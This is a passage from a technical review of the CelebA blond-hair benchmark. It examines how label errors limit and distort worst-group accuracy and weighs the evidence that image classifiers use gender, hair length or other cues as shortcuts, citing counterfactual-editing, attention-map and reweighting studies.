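Errors on hair colour probably cluster near the boundary between blond and light brown, because a labeller is much more likely to make a mistake on a man with sandy hair than on one with black hair. Many of these may be ambiguous labels rather than clear errors. The illustration assumes instead that errors are random across images. If errors do cluster, their number depends on how many men have hair near the boundary, and most of the 66,874 men don't affect it.

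The evidence about Male is harder to reconcile. If 4.2% of the 4,488 Male labels in the duplicate pairs were careless slips, about 190 would be wrong, and the other copy would contradict nearly all of them, but there were only 12 conflicts. Labellers may have made the same mistake on both copies, for instance because a woman's face looked masculine to them. The auditors may also have made some of the mistakes, since they saw only a cropped face. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for necklaces and neckties, which the crop may cut out, and cropping can also remove clues to gender.

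Terhörst and colleagues found no errors in 50 images labelled Male, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of a few percent. If the true rate were 4.2%, a sample of 50 would contain no errors about 12% of the time.

Other researchers have been more critical of the gender label. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) lists gender and age among the CelebA features that "often are incorrect or mislabeled". Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, compared the labels on different photographs of the same person in the test set. Their measure is 0 if all of a person's photographs have the same label and 100 if the labels are evenly split. They found conflicts even in attributes that should not change, and proposed replacing the labels with a network's prediction from the clearest or most confidently classified photographs.

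This comparison works better for gender than for hair, because people dye their hair. Even for gender, conflicting labels may not mean that one is wrong, because some CelebA photographs are listed under the wrong person. Wu and colleagues still found a few identity errors in a version of the dataset with cleaned-up identities and about 5,100 fewer images.

### Do label errors cap the score?

If a tenth of the men labeled blond in the test set had dark hair, a model that judged hair perfectly would score 90% on that group. Several methods score close to that, so label errors may be limiting their scores.

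Puli and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked why models trained with their margin-control losses reached 100% accuracy on artificial data but not on CelebA. They cut the four groups to equal size, which removed the correlation between hair and gender and left about 5,000 training images. A model trained on these images with one of the losses scored 89% on the worst group. They displayed 56 of the test images that it misclassified, including a blond man labeled non-blond and a woman labeled blond whose hair was not blond.

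Gender is unlikely to explain the remaining errors because it was not correlated with hair color in the training data, and the pictures show that some labels are wrong. But Puli and colleagues did not report how many errors came from bad labels, and some may be due to the small training set. The pictures also provide little evidence about blond men. If the model were 89% accurate on all four groups, it would make about 2,200 errors on the test set, only 20 of them on blond men. A random sample of 56 errors would probably include at most one blond man.

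In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2-VL zero-shot whether the person in each image had blond hair. It labelled 96.6% of blond men as blond, but also 18.3% of non-blond men and 25.2% of non-blond women. The result for blond men seems to contradict the idea of a ceiling near 90%, but at these rates the model would label about 1,380 non-blond men in the standard test set as blond, along with 174 of the 180 blond men. Its worst-group accuracy, on non-blond women, is 74.8%, well below that of Group DRO.

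Qwen2-VL evidently applies "blond" more loosely than CelebA's labellers did, so its score of 96.63% does not show that a model using the labellers' standard could score as high. The test images may also differ from the usual 180, since no whole number out of 180 gives 96.63%, but 1,690 of the 1,749 blond men in the full dataset does.

The result does limit how many of the blond labels on men are careless errors. If labellers had accidentally marked some typical non-blond men as blond, Qwen2-VL would classify about 82% of those men as not blond. It classified only 3.4% of all the men labelled blond as not blond, so at most about 4% of the group could be errors of this kind. If 48% were, as in the illustration above, its accuracy on the group could have been no higher than about 61%, so random hair errors on that scale look very unlikely.

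Borderline hair could still account for many wrong or disputed labels, because a model with a loose standard would classify most of it as blond. Hosseini and colleagues say that where Qwen2-VL and the labels differ, the hair colour is often ambiguous even to people. The calculation also does not rule out blond women labelled Male, since the model would classify them as blond too.

#### Learning the labellers' mistakes

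A trained model can also score higher than a perfect judge of hair would, if it learns the labellers' habits. Wu and colleagues showed this with another attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open. They estimated that 21% of the "closed" labels and 1.6% of the "open" ones were wrong. To correct them, they relabelled about 30% of the dataset by hand and used the agreement between several classifiers to decide which other images needed checking. They then trained four kinds of network on the original or the corrected labels:

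| Training labels | Accuracy on original test labels | Accuracy on corrected test labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 94% | 85–86% |
| Corrected | 85–86% | 95% |

Networks trained on the corrected labels were better at telling whether a mouth was open, but they scored about 8 points lower on the original test. The networks trained on the original labels had learned some of the labellers' mistakes, and those mistakes counted as correct under the original test labels.

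The same could happen with blond hair. If labellers required lighter hair to call a man blond than a woman, for example, a network could learn this rule and score well on the test by applying it. Zero-shot models cannot learn such rules from CelebA, which puts them at a disadvantage unrelated to how well they recognise hair colour.

Label errors therefore don't set a firm limit on scores, but they make small improvements in high scores harder to interpret. If the 6% error rate that Terhörst and colleagues found for blond labels held for men, about 11 of the 180 men labelled blond would be mislabelled, and a classifier that always judged hair colour correctly would score 94%. D2CP's 91.8% is about four images below that. If a method got another five or six images right, the score alone could not show whether it was better at recognising blond men or at predicting the labellers' choices.

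### Why upweighting also amplifies errors

Many methods that improve accuracy on blond men give more weight to images with a high loss. An image can have a high loss because it is unusual or because its label is wrong, and the loss does not indicate which. For example, a correctly labeled blond man and a dark-haired man mislabeled as blond may have equally high losses.

JTT can amplify errors in the hair labels because it trains a second network on extra copies of the images the first one misclassified. The better the first network is at classifying hair, the more reliably its prediction will differ from a wrong label, and JTT counts each difference as a mistake. Puli and colleagues tried giving the misclassified images 20, 50 or 100 times the normal weight. Suppose that only 0.1% of non-blond men, or 67 images, were labeled blond, and that JTT included 50 copies of each. These images would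 appear 3,350 times in the second training set, and the share of non-blond men labeled blond would rise from 0.1% to about 5%.

CVaR DRO is probably more vulnerable to label errors because it keeps training on whichever images currently have the highest loss. A network soon fits most correctly labelled images, so mislabelled ones tend to keep the highest losses. In the JTT experiments, about 87% of the images that CVaR DRO selected were not blond men, and these probably included mislabelled or ambiguous images. This could help explain why its average accuracy was only 82.5%.

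Group DRO weights whole groups rather than individual images, so a woman wrongly labelled blond gets no extra weight for that error. But it raises the weight of the entire blond male group, including any dark-haired men mislabelled as blond. With weak regularisation, the network can memorise these images. The strong regularisation that Group DRO needs makes that harder, so their loss stays high, which keeps the group's weight high. Training then pushes the network towards classifying dark-haired men as blond. Subsampling avoids this feedback, but it keeps every image in the smallest group, so any errors there become a larger share of the training set.

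Refitting only the last layer, as DFR does, has a similar weakness. DFR uses all 182 blond men in the validation set, so each makes up about 0.5% of that group's examples. Even a few wrong labels could move the decision boundary.

Researchers have tested some methods against label errors they added themselves. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) retrains models on half of the validation set, with noisy hair labels, and keeps the other half as a "clean" holdout. If "clean" means CelebA's original labels, as it seems to, the holdout contains whatever errors the labelling company made. This experiment can show whether a method works despite random errors, but systematic errors are harder to detect because they occur in the holdout too. Delzer and Bender also use the original labels, but they acknowledge that these are inconsistent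 and partly inaccurate, and say the methods they test therefore need some robustness to noise.

### A corrected test set

None of these audits provides a corrected blond-hair test set. The labels that Wu and colleagues released cover only the mouth attribute. MAAD-Face has new blond labels, but for a different set of 3.3 million photographs. Terhörst and colleagues produced them with a classifier trained on CelebA and left a label blank whenever the classifier's confidence was too low. Their evaluators agreed with all 100 of the blond labels they checked, probably in part because borderline hair was left unlabeled. The classifier may also have had low confidence on blond men, so labels could be missing for many of the people a test would need most.

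One person could recheck the 180 images labelled as blond men in CelebA's test set in less than an hour. This would catch the errors that affect worst-group accuracy most directly, but it would miss blond men mislabelled as non-blond or as women. To find those, annotators would also need to check the 7,535 images labelled as non-blond men and the 2,480 labelled as blond women. Checking all three groups at five seconds per image would take each annotator about 14 hours.

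The annotators would need a written definition of "blond", with examples of sandy, grey and dyed hair, and a third option for unclear cases. They should also see the full photograph so that cropping does not hide the hair. Wu and colleagues added a third option for mouths hidden behind objects such as microphones. Their supplementary examples include corrupted images, painted faces and photographs of two people, for which a yes-or-no label may make no sense. If several people labelled each image independently, researchers could report accuracy separately for men whom everyone calls blond and men whose labels differ between annotators.

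## Does the classifier use gender as a shortcut?

The evidence only partly supports the usual explanation for why a classifier misses blond men, which is that it uses gender as a shortcut. A low score on blond men would not show the cause, even if the test set were perfectly labelled. When researchers edited photographs to change the apparent sex of a face but not its hair colour, about one in ten of an ordinarily trained model's answers changed. Edits to hair length changed more answers. A model trained to ignore the sex of the face still did far worse on blond men than on blond women.

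### Correlation, failure and use

Gender is a shortcut if the model fails on blond men because it uses gender. CelebA's label counts show that hair colour and gender are correlated, and testing a model can show that it fails on blond men, but neither shows that the model's use of gender causes those failures.

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) gives examples where the correlation between two attributes does not show whether a classifier uses one to predict the other. CelebA's Male and Big_Nose labels are strongly correlated, and so are classifiers' predictions of them, but editing photographs to change one of these predictions hardly changed the other. The labels for pointy noses and smiling are only weakly correlated, yet edits aimed at one prediction also changed the other.

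A network receives only pixels, so it can use gender only through visible cues such as a beard, a jawline, makeup or long hair, which all carry some information about the gender label. The clearest test is whether the model's answer changes when those cues change and the hair colour does not. Hair length complicates this test because it is a gender cue and also determines how much hair there is to judge.

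### How much gender is worth to a classifier

Bayes' rule shows how a classifier could use gender even if it relied mainly on hair. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds of blond after seeing the hair = odds of blond before seeing it × strength of the hair evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common that appearance is among blond people than among non-blond people. To make as few errors as possible, a classifier should answer "blond" whenever the final odds are better than even. The evidence must therefore outweigh the initial odds against blond, which come from the training counts:

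| What the classifier takes into account | Non-blond images | Blond images | Evidence needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hair only | 138,503 | 24,267 | 5.7 to 1 |
| Hair, and that the person is a woman | 71,629 | 22,880 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Hair, and that the person is a man | 66,874 | 1,387 | 48 to 1 |

If the evidence from a man's hair favors blond by between 5.7 to 1 and 48 to 1, a classifier that ignores gender will label him blond, but one that uses gender will not.

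The effect on accuracy depends on how often hair is ambiguous. Suppose that each photograph gives one reading of how light the hair is. The readings follow bell curves of equal width for blond and non-blond people, and the two averages are three standard deviations apart. With CelebA's group sizes, the best possible classifiers would then have these accuracies:

| Group | Ignoring gender | Using gender |
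|---|---:|---:|
| Non-blond women | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| Non-blond men | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Blond women | 82.1% | 86.9% |
| Blond men | 82.1% | 58.2% |
| All images | 95.7% | 96.4% |

Using gender raises average accuracy by less than a percentage point but lowers accuracy on blond men by 24 points. The classifier still relies mainly on hair, since it labels very dark hair "not blond" and very light hair "blond" regardless of gender. The blond men it mislabels because of their gender are those whose hair is in between. In the Waterbirds test set, by contrast, background is not correlated with bird type, so using the background would lower average test accuracy.

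This calculation assumes that some hair is ambiguous, whereas Puli and colleagues assume that hair colour completely determines the CelebA label. Under their assumption, the best possible classifier ignores gender, and a model uses gender only because of how ordinary training works on a limited number of images.

The two accounts lead to different predictions about larger datasets. If the label depends only on visible hair colour, ordinary training on unlimited data should in principle find a classifier that ignores gender. If hair is often ambiguous, more data with the same mix of people would only help the model estimate more precisely how well gender predicts the label. The annotators in the audit by Wu and colleagues disagreed about blond hair on 10% of images, so ambiguity is probably common enough to matter. Both mechanisms could operate in the same network.

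### Other reasons to miss blond men

Blond hair is uncommon overall, which causes some of the difficulty. In the example above, the classifier that ignores gender still misses 18% of blond people, because it predicts blond only when the evidence favors blond by at least 5.7 to 1. But this affects women and men equally, so it can't explain the gap of about 42 points between blond women and blond men in the JTT experiments.

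Even if the classifier doesn't use gender, the shortage of blond men could explain why its accuracy differs between the sexes. Blond hair may look different when it is cropped short or combed back, and a network trained on few such examples may not learn to recognise it. However, refitting only the last layer works well, which suggests that an ordinarily trained network already has most of the features it needs.

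Blond men may also be harder to recognise from their hair alone. If blond men in CelebA tend to have shorter or darker hair than blond women, a classifier that ignored gender would still miss more of them. In the bell-curve example, suppose blond men's readings were on average 0.7 standard deviations closer to those of non-blond people, about a quarter of the distance between the two averages. The classifier that ignores gender would then recognise 58% of blond men, the same as the one that uses it. Either explanation could therefore account for a low score on blond men.

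CelebA has no label for hair length, so *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) treats wavy hair as the nearest substitute. In its experiments, the edits that made a gender classifier predict "male" included removing makeup, lipstick and waves.

Wavy hair is also directly associated with blond hair, since 46% of blond people have it, compared with 29% of others. But learning that someone has wavy hair multiplies the odds that they are blond by only about 1.6, while learning that they are a man divides those odds by more than eight.

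Hats and baldness are much stronger cues, but they apply to fewer people. A model that always answered "not blond" for people who were bald or wearing a hat would be wrong on only about a dozen of the blond training images, so this rule can't account for the missed blond men. It could cause some errors if the network also treated a receding hairline or very short hair as missing hair. Label errors could also lower the score, whatever cues the model uses.

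### Where the network looks

*Attention IoU* tests for shortcuts by comparing the parts of a photograph that affect different predictions. Its maps come from GradCAM, a technique that estimates how strongly each region of an image influences a network's output. The researchers scale two maps so that each adds up to 1, then calculate their overlap:

overlap = sum of (A × B) / sum of ((A + B) / 2)²

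A and B are the values of the two maps at the same position, and the sums run over all positions. Identical maps score 1 and maps with nothing in common score 0. If one map is entirely on the hair and the other is split equally between the hair and the eyes, the overlap is 0.8, so maps with a fairly high score can still differ substantially.

The measure works well on Waterbirds, where the bird and the background are in different parts of the image. As the researchers raised the share of birds on matching backgrounds from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%, and the overlap between the network's map and the outline of the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42.

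For CelebA they trained a ResNet-50 on a subset of 30,000 images for which other researchers had outlined the hair, eyes, nose and other features. They then compared the map for each attribute with the map for Male:

| Attribute | Overlap with the Male map | Correlation between predictions of the attribute and of Male |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wearing_Lipstick | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.86 | 0.26 |
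| Blond_Hair | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Wavy_Hair | 0.65 | 0.37 |

The correlations are absolute values. Black_Hair had the lowest overlap of all the attributes, at 0.63, so Blond_Hair is towards the bottom of the range. The Male map is strongest around the eyes, eyebrows and mouth. The Blond_Hair map is stronger on the hair than the Male map, but it is also stronger around the eyes than the Wavy_Hair map. The researchers take this as a sign that the network has linked blond hair to gender in a way it has not linked wavy hair.

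An attention map shows where a network responds, but not which colour, shape or texture it responds to. A network that responds to eyebrows could be using their shape to infer gender, or their colour to judge whether hair is blond or just brightly lit. Location can be misleading, as it was for eyeglasses and gender, which had similar maps. When the researchers trained separate gender models on people with and without glasses, the model for people with glasses relied mainly on the mouth instead of the eyes. They concluded that the maps were similar because both attributes involve the eye region, not because the network used one to predict the other.

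Gender is an especially difficult case for this kind of test. *Decompose-and-Compose* distinguishes between spurious parts of an image, such as the background in Waterbirds, and spurious attributes of the object itself, such as the colour of a digit. Gender is partly both, because it shows in the jaw and mouth but also in the length and style of the hair. If a network used hair length as a sign of gender, its map would highlight the hair, just as it would if the network used hair colour.

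A classifier can also focus on the right part of an image and still do poorly on the rare group. In Waterbirds, *Decompose-and-Compose* found that models with ordinary training gave more weight on average to the bird than to the background, although such models still fail when the background is misleading. Across 17 CelebA attributes, *Attention IoU* found no strong relationship between worst-group accuracy and how well the network's attention map matched the relevant part of the face.

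#### Changing the correlation

The same researchers also varied the number of training images in each of the four groups so that the correlation between Blond_Hair and Male ranged from −0.5 to −0.1, while keeping the total number of images constant. They did the same for Wavy_Hair. If the overlap with the Male map came from the correlation between the labels, it should shrink as that correlation weakened.

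The classifier used gender as a shortcut for wavy hair but not for blond hair. The researchers measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was about 0.78 for Wavy_Hair. For Blond_Hair they report 0.007 in the text and 0.073 in a figure, both too close to 0 to suggest a relationship. They conclude that something unlabeled probably links blond hair and gender in the photographs, and mention earlier work that identified hair length and the visible area of hair as hidden biases in CelebA.

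They also suggest that methods that rebalance the groups might work poorly on blond hair for this reason. That does not fit the 2019 experiments, in which upweighting alone raised worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points.

The threshold calculation gives one way to reconcile the two findings. Balancing the groups lowers the hair evidence needed to classify a man as blond from 48:1 to 1:1, but the network could still examine the same parts of the face and hair. Many of its answers might then change while its attention map stayed nearly the same. The resampling experiment is therefore good evidence that the label correlation does not cause the overlap between the maps, but weak evidence about why models miss blond men.

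### Editing photographs until the answer changes

Cohen and colleagues used a method called counterfactual alignment, which tests whether two classifiers respond to the same features:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and reconstructs it, encodes a photograph.
2. The method changes those numbers in the direction that most reduces the blond classifier's output. It stops when the predicted probability of "blond" has fallen by 0.6, or when further changes start to raise it.
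3. The autoencoder turns the changed numbers back into a photograph.
4. A separate gender classifier scores the reconstructed photographs from before and after the change.

They summarise the result as

relative change = change in the gender classifier's output / change in the blond classifier's output

A value near 0 means the edit hardly affects the gender classifier, and a negative value means the face becomes more "male" as it becomes less "blond". As a check, the researchers made a smile classifier depend on arched eyebrows by adding part of an eyebrow classifier's output to its own output. On an example photograph, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97.

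With 1,024 images from CelebA's test set, the relative change was −0.052 for an ordinarily trained blond classifier and +0.025 for one trained with Group DRO. The link with gender was therefore weaker and opposite in sign with Group DRO, but it was already small with ordinary training. For the ordinarily trained classifier, an edit that reduced the probability of "blond" by 0.6 would typically raise the gender classifier's probability of "male" by only about 0.03. On Waterbirds, the ordinarily trained model's relative change was 0.35 with a water classifier and −0.36 with a land classifier, both about seven times the CelebA figure in magnitude.

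Even the small effect on CelebA could arise because the gender classifier responds to hair colour itself. *Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020) found this behaviour when it edited faces to change a gender classifier's output. The edits repeatedly gave men blond hair to change the output to "female", and darkened women's hair to change it to "male". If Cohen and colleagues' gender classifier behaves similarly, darkening someone's hair would make it output "male" more often. The relative change would then be negative even for a blond classifier that ignored gender completely. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem in general terms and recommend checking results with several classifiers trained on different datasets.

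The difference between the two blond classifiers is harder to explain by hair colour alone. If only hair colour affected the gender classifier, darkening the hair should have raised its "male" output for the Group DRO model too, but that model's relative change was slightly positive. Group DRO therefore seems to have changed which features the edits altered. Those features could include hair length, which the gender classifier presumably also responds to.

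Group DRO also improved how the model ranked images. The researchers say they measured this on the groups that break the correlation, such as blond men and non-blond women. The chance that the model gave a random blond image a higher score than a random non-blond one rose from 91% to 95%. Making the model more likely to predict "blond" for everyone would not have changed this figure, because the scores would have stayed in the same order. The rarity of blond hair therefore doesn't fully explain the ordinary model's errors.

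A second comparison in the same paper tested FLAC, a training method that discourages a network's features from encoding gender. With FLAC, the relative change went from −0.081 to −0.039 at one strength and −0.051 at a higher one, while the ranking measure rose from 77% to 93% and 92%. Both FLAC models ranked images well, even though their links with the gender classifier were about as strong as the ordinary model's in the Group DRO comparison. Relative change is evidently not a precise guide to how much a shortcut harms a model.

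### Comparing gender with simpler shortcuts

Delzer and Bender compared blond hair with other tasks in their April 2026 reproducibility study. They call gender "arguably the most complex" of their spurious attributes because a network has to combine many features to recognise it, including beards, hairstyles, chins, eyebrows and makeup. Networks tend to rely on simple cues, so the researchers expected them to be less likely to use gender as a shortcut than a watermark or a bright background.

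They deliberately made the training sets small and skewed. The blond-hair version had 800 training images, of which 392 showed blond women, 200 non-blond women, 200 non-blond men and only eight blond men. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each task, and ordinary training gave these results on test images:

| Task | Spurious attribute | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark | 1.0% |
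| Bright or dark square | Brightness of the background | 12.0% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 40.6% |
| Cancerous or healthy tissue | Colour typical of one hospital's images | 42.1% |

The failure on blond hair is much milder than with the watermark or the bright background, as predicted. But the tissue images, where the spurious attribute is just a colour, gave almost the same result as blond hair. The tasks also differ in how hard the intended feature is to learn. A network may rely on the watermark partly because smiles are harder to recognise than hair colour, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of gender's complexity. Having only eight blond men to learn from could also account for much of the 40.6%.

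Attempts to repair the network give more direct evidence that it uses gender. RR-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that best separates men from women, then continues training with a penalty whenever a small step in that direction would change the prediction. This raised worst-group accuracy from 40.6% to 66.1%. P-ClArC, which removes differences along such a direction and then continues training, raised it to 55.8%. Group DRO reached only 43.0% on the same data, but the researchers applied it to an already trained network instead of using it from the start.

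One would expect a large gain from making a network less sensitive to gender if it had been using gender. However, the average of the four group accuracies rose only from 76.2% to 78.6% with RR-ClArC. If blond men were the worst group throughout, accuracy on the other three groups fell by about 5 points on average. The repaired network may therefore have become more likely to answer "blond" in general. The direction for gender probably also includes hair length, and the researchers chose each method's settings using a validation set with only two blond men.

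They also tried to discover the shortcut automatically by grouping images according to which regions had influenced the network. On the blond-hair task, the groups often matched background colour instead of gender. They suspect that background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in their small sample. Gender could still be a shortcut, because eight blond men may be too few to form a recognisable group, and maps of influential regions have the same limits as the attention maps above.

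### Changing the face but not the hair

The most direct test is to change the gender cues in a photograph, keep the hair colour the same and see whether the classifier's prediction changes. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a set of CelebA images for this purpose in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* They say "sex" instead of "gender" because they edited physical features such as facial hair, jawlines and brow ridges.

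The researchers instructed an image editor to turn women into men and men into women, making 720 pairs of original and edited photographs with equal numbers from the four groups. Five people then checked whether each edit had changed the right features and preserved the rest of the face, and 230 pairs passed. Five other people judged that the sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of these pairs, and that blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in an average of 96.0%.

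A ResNet-18 trained in the standard way changed its blond-hair prediction on 10.3% of the pairs, or about 24 of them. This is good evidence that the apparent sex of a face affects some predictions. Small differences in hair colour could still explain some of these changes, since an editor might slightly darken the hair when it makes a face more masculine, and people might not notice.

The effect looks too small to explain the whole failure. On the original test set, the same model recognised blond men 47 percentage points less often than blond women. If the edited features caused that entire gap, changing them should reverse the answer for at least 47% of typical blond people. If half of the pairs show blond people, that would be at least 23% of all answers, more than twice the observed share. The comparison is rough, because the 230 pairs that passed the checks may not be typical or evenly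 divided between the groups.

#### Hair length

Jung and colleagues suspected that hair length caused much of the remaining gap. They took 160 photographs, 40 from each group, and painted rough strokes of hair or background colour to lengthen or shorten the hair. An image generator then turned the strokes into realistic hair. These edits changed 15.3% of the ordinary model's answers.

They next trained a model using counterfactual pairing, which penalizes the model for giving different outputs to an original photograph and its sex-edited version. They also developed their own method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, which trains a new model to match an ordinary model's average internal response to the two versions.

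| Training method | Answers changed by sex edits | Answers changed by hair-length edits | Gap between men and women | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 points | 95.5% |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 points | 94.1% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 points | 93.1% |

Counterfactual pairing almost eliminated the model's response to the sex edits, but the gap did not shrink. It should have shrunk if the model had missed blond men mainly because of their jaws, beards and brows. Instead, the model became more sensitive to hair length. The researchers suggest that when a network can no longer use one shortcut, it relies more on a correlated one.

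The results on the edited photographs support the same conclusion. The gap between the sexes was 15.9 points for the ordinary model and 62.8 points for the one trained with counterfactual pairing. This is probably because an edited face has the features of one sex and the hair of the other. These cues would partly cancel out in the ordinary model, while the model trained with pairing does not use the face but still responds to the hair.

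The researchers looked for other possible cues by testing what a simple classifier could identify from the internal features of the model trained with counterfactual pairing. The classifier identified hats with 72.6% accuracy, bangs with 68.1% and hair length with 64.9%, but pale skin with only 50.8%. All of these attributes are correlated with sex in the edited set. These results do not prove that the model uses the attributes, but hats and bangs are plausible cues along with hair length.

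Jung and colleagues also prove that if a model's answers never depend on the apparent sex of the face, the gap between men and women can't be larger than the most its answers can vary with some other attribute, such as hair length, when hair colour is fixed. A model that responded to neither sex nor any attribute correlated with it would have no gap.

The proof assumes that, among people with the same hair label, hair colour looks the same in men and women. If blond men in CelebA tend to have darker hair than blond women, a model could ignore both sex and hair length and still miss blond men more often. The experiments do not rule this out. Hair length is also partly relevant, because shortening someone's hair removes some of the evidence about its colour. It may therefore be reasonable for a model to be less confident about a thin strip of blond hair than about long blond hair.

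Reweighting the training images by group, without any edited photographs, reduced the share of answers that changed under sex edits from 10.3% to 5.5% and the gap from 47 to 24 points. This standard remedy therefore seems to reduce reliance on the face. But the results for counterfactual pairing suggest that reducing this reliance is not enough to close the gap, and reweighting also makes a model more likely to predict "blond".

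### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could settle whether the classifier uses gender as a shortcut by varying hair colour, hair length and the sex of the face separately in the same photographs. They could start with a photograph of a dark-haired person, lighten the hair in small, measured steps, and record the shade at which the classifier first labels it "blond". They would repeat this with masculine and feminine versions of the face, each with short and long hair.

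If the classifier uses the face as a shortcut, the masculine version will need lighter hair than the feminine one, at the same length, to be classified as blond. Based on the training counts, the hair evidence needed for a man is about 15 times that needed for a woman, so a classifier that made full use of gender would give a man a 6% chance of being blond when it gave a woman with identical hair 50%. If only hair length changes the point where the prediction switches to blond, the cause is the amount of hair or long hair's association with women. If neither the face nor hair length changes that point, the classifier treats the same hair equally on men and women, and the explanation must lie in how blond men's hair looks in CelebA or in the labels.

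Jung and colleagues' edits come closest to this design, since they change sex and hair length separately, but they do not vary hair colour in steps. Their results could be more informative if they also gave the direction of each change for each group. If the classifier uses gender as a shortcut, most changes should be from "blond" to "not blond" when a blond woman is edited into a man, and the reverse when a blond man is edited into a woman. The annotators rejected 80% of the edits that started from men and 57% of those that started from women, which leaves only about 70 original men, blond and non-blond together, far too few for a firm answer about blond men.

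## Other attribute pairs drawn from CelebA

Any of CelebA's 40 labels can be the target and any other can be the spurious attribute, which gives 1,560 possible tests. Results from the pairs researchers have tried suggest that ordinary training fails about as badly on blond hair as on other targets, but that the failure on blond hair can be repaired better than most once the groups are known.

### Heavy makeup

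Several papers used heavy makeup as a second test alongside blond hair, again with gender as the spurious attribute. Qraitem and colleagues dropped heavy makeup after checking its labels. They showed three annotators 200 pairs of images, each with one image labelled as showing heavy makeup and one labelled as not, and asked which person was wearing it. On average, the annotators contradicted the dataset 32.3% of the time. Random guessing would contradict it 50% of the time, so the annotators did about as well as if they had agreed with the labels on about a third of the pairs and guessed on the rest.

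This error rate doesn't apply to the whole dataset, because half of the pairs included a man labelled as wearing heavy makeup, and such men are very rare in CelebA. But worst-group accuracy depends on those images. The test set then in use had only nine of them, so each one accounted for 11 percentage points of that accuracy. In four of the nine, Qraitem and colleagues could not tell by eye whether the man was wearing heavy makeup. Three of the other five showed the same person, so the clear cases came from at most three people.

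Knowing the groups during training doesn't help much when the target is heavy makeup. In *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, Seo, Lee and Han (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on each of several CelebA labels, with gender as the spurious attribute. On heavy makeup, worst-group accuracy was 17.4% with ordinary training and 21.4% with Group DRO, which uses the group labels. On blond hair, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 47 points. The men's makeup labels may be too unreliable to learn from, or too few.

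Seo and colleagues kept a target only if its smallest test group had at least ten images, which is a low threshold. No_Beard seems to have barely met it. On its worst group, one method scored exactly 20% and another exactly 40% in all three runs, which suggests the group had only ten images. These images are probably the ones labelled as both female and bearded. Many of them must have a wrong beard or gender label, so a low score is weak evidence about the model.

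### Age

Older men and younger women are overrepresented in CelebA, so a model that estimates age might use gender. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, strengthened this correlation by selecting a subset of the images, then looked for the resulting mistakes automatically:

1. Run the trained age model on validation images balanced by age and gender.
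2. Convert the images to lists of numbers with CLIP.
3. For each age class, fit a linear classifier that separates the images the model got right from those it got wrong.
4. Use this classifier to flag other images the model is likely to get wrong.

Older women and younger men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the flagged images. The linear classifier received no gender labels, although the researchers needed them to balance the validation set. The classifier separated right from wrong answers more accurately as the researchers strengthened the correlation, as expected if gender caused the mistakes.

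The two difficult groups in this test together make up a third of the data, while blond men are under 1% of CelebA, so a model can evidently have trouble with groups that are not especially rare. The failure also appears on the ordinary dataset, without strengthening the correlation. With Young as the target, Seo and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy there of 52.8% with ordinary training and 76.3% with Group DRO.

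The right answer is harder to determine for the Young label, because it records how old someone looked to a stranger, and makeup can change that. A model that responds to makeup may be using it as a cue for gender, but it may also be predicting apparent age from the same evidence the labeller used.

### Smiling, black hair and attractiveness

Some labels don't produce a failure. Seo and colleagues counted a target as biased if a model's accuracy over all images was more than 5 points above the mean of its accuracies on the four groups. Six targets fell below this threshold: smiling, black hair, attractiveness, eyeglasses, high cheekbones and an open mouth.

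Predicting smiling is a good control for the blond-hair test because it uses the same photographs and gender labels. Ordinary training and Group DRO both scored 88.5% on the worst group for smiling, so a network trained on CelebA doesn't automatically do much worse on one sex.

Attractive shows why a low worst-group score is not enough to diagnose a shortcut. Its worst group scored 63.6% with ordinary training, but Group DRO raised this only to 66.3%, and the ordinary model averaged just 76.1% across the four groups. Attractiveness is a matter of taste, so the model does poorly on everyone. (The label has drawn other objections too, which concern whether it should exist at all.)

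Black hair is the closest comparison to blond hair. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, two annotators disagreed about black hair more than twice as often as about blond hair, yet worst-group accuracy under ordinary training was 75.5% for black hair and 41.0% for blond hair. Ambiguous labels alone are evidently not enough to cause a large failure. This fits the odds calculation for blond hair, in which an ambiguous shade lowers accuracy for men only because gender predicts the label so well.

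Qraitem and colleagues used Smiling and Black_Hair as tests in place of heavy makeup, hoping for more consistent labels. The natural correlations with gender were too weak to make much difference, so the researchers discarded images to strengthen them. The table gives accuracy on the groups that go against the correlation. The blond-hair training set in this comparison also had a strengthened correlation.

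| Target | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smiling | 84.3% | 92.2% |
| Black_Hair | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Blond_Hair | 66.3% | 89.4% |

Even after the correlations for smiles and black hair were strengthened, ordinary training failed much less on them than on blond hair. The three correlations may still differ in strength, so the comparison doesn't show that blond hair is inherently more vulnerable.

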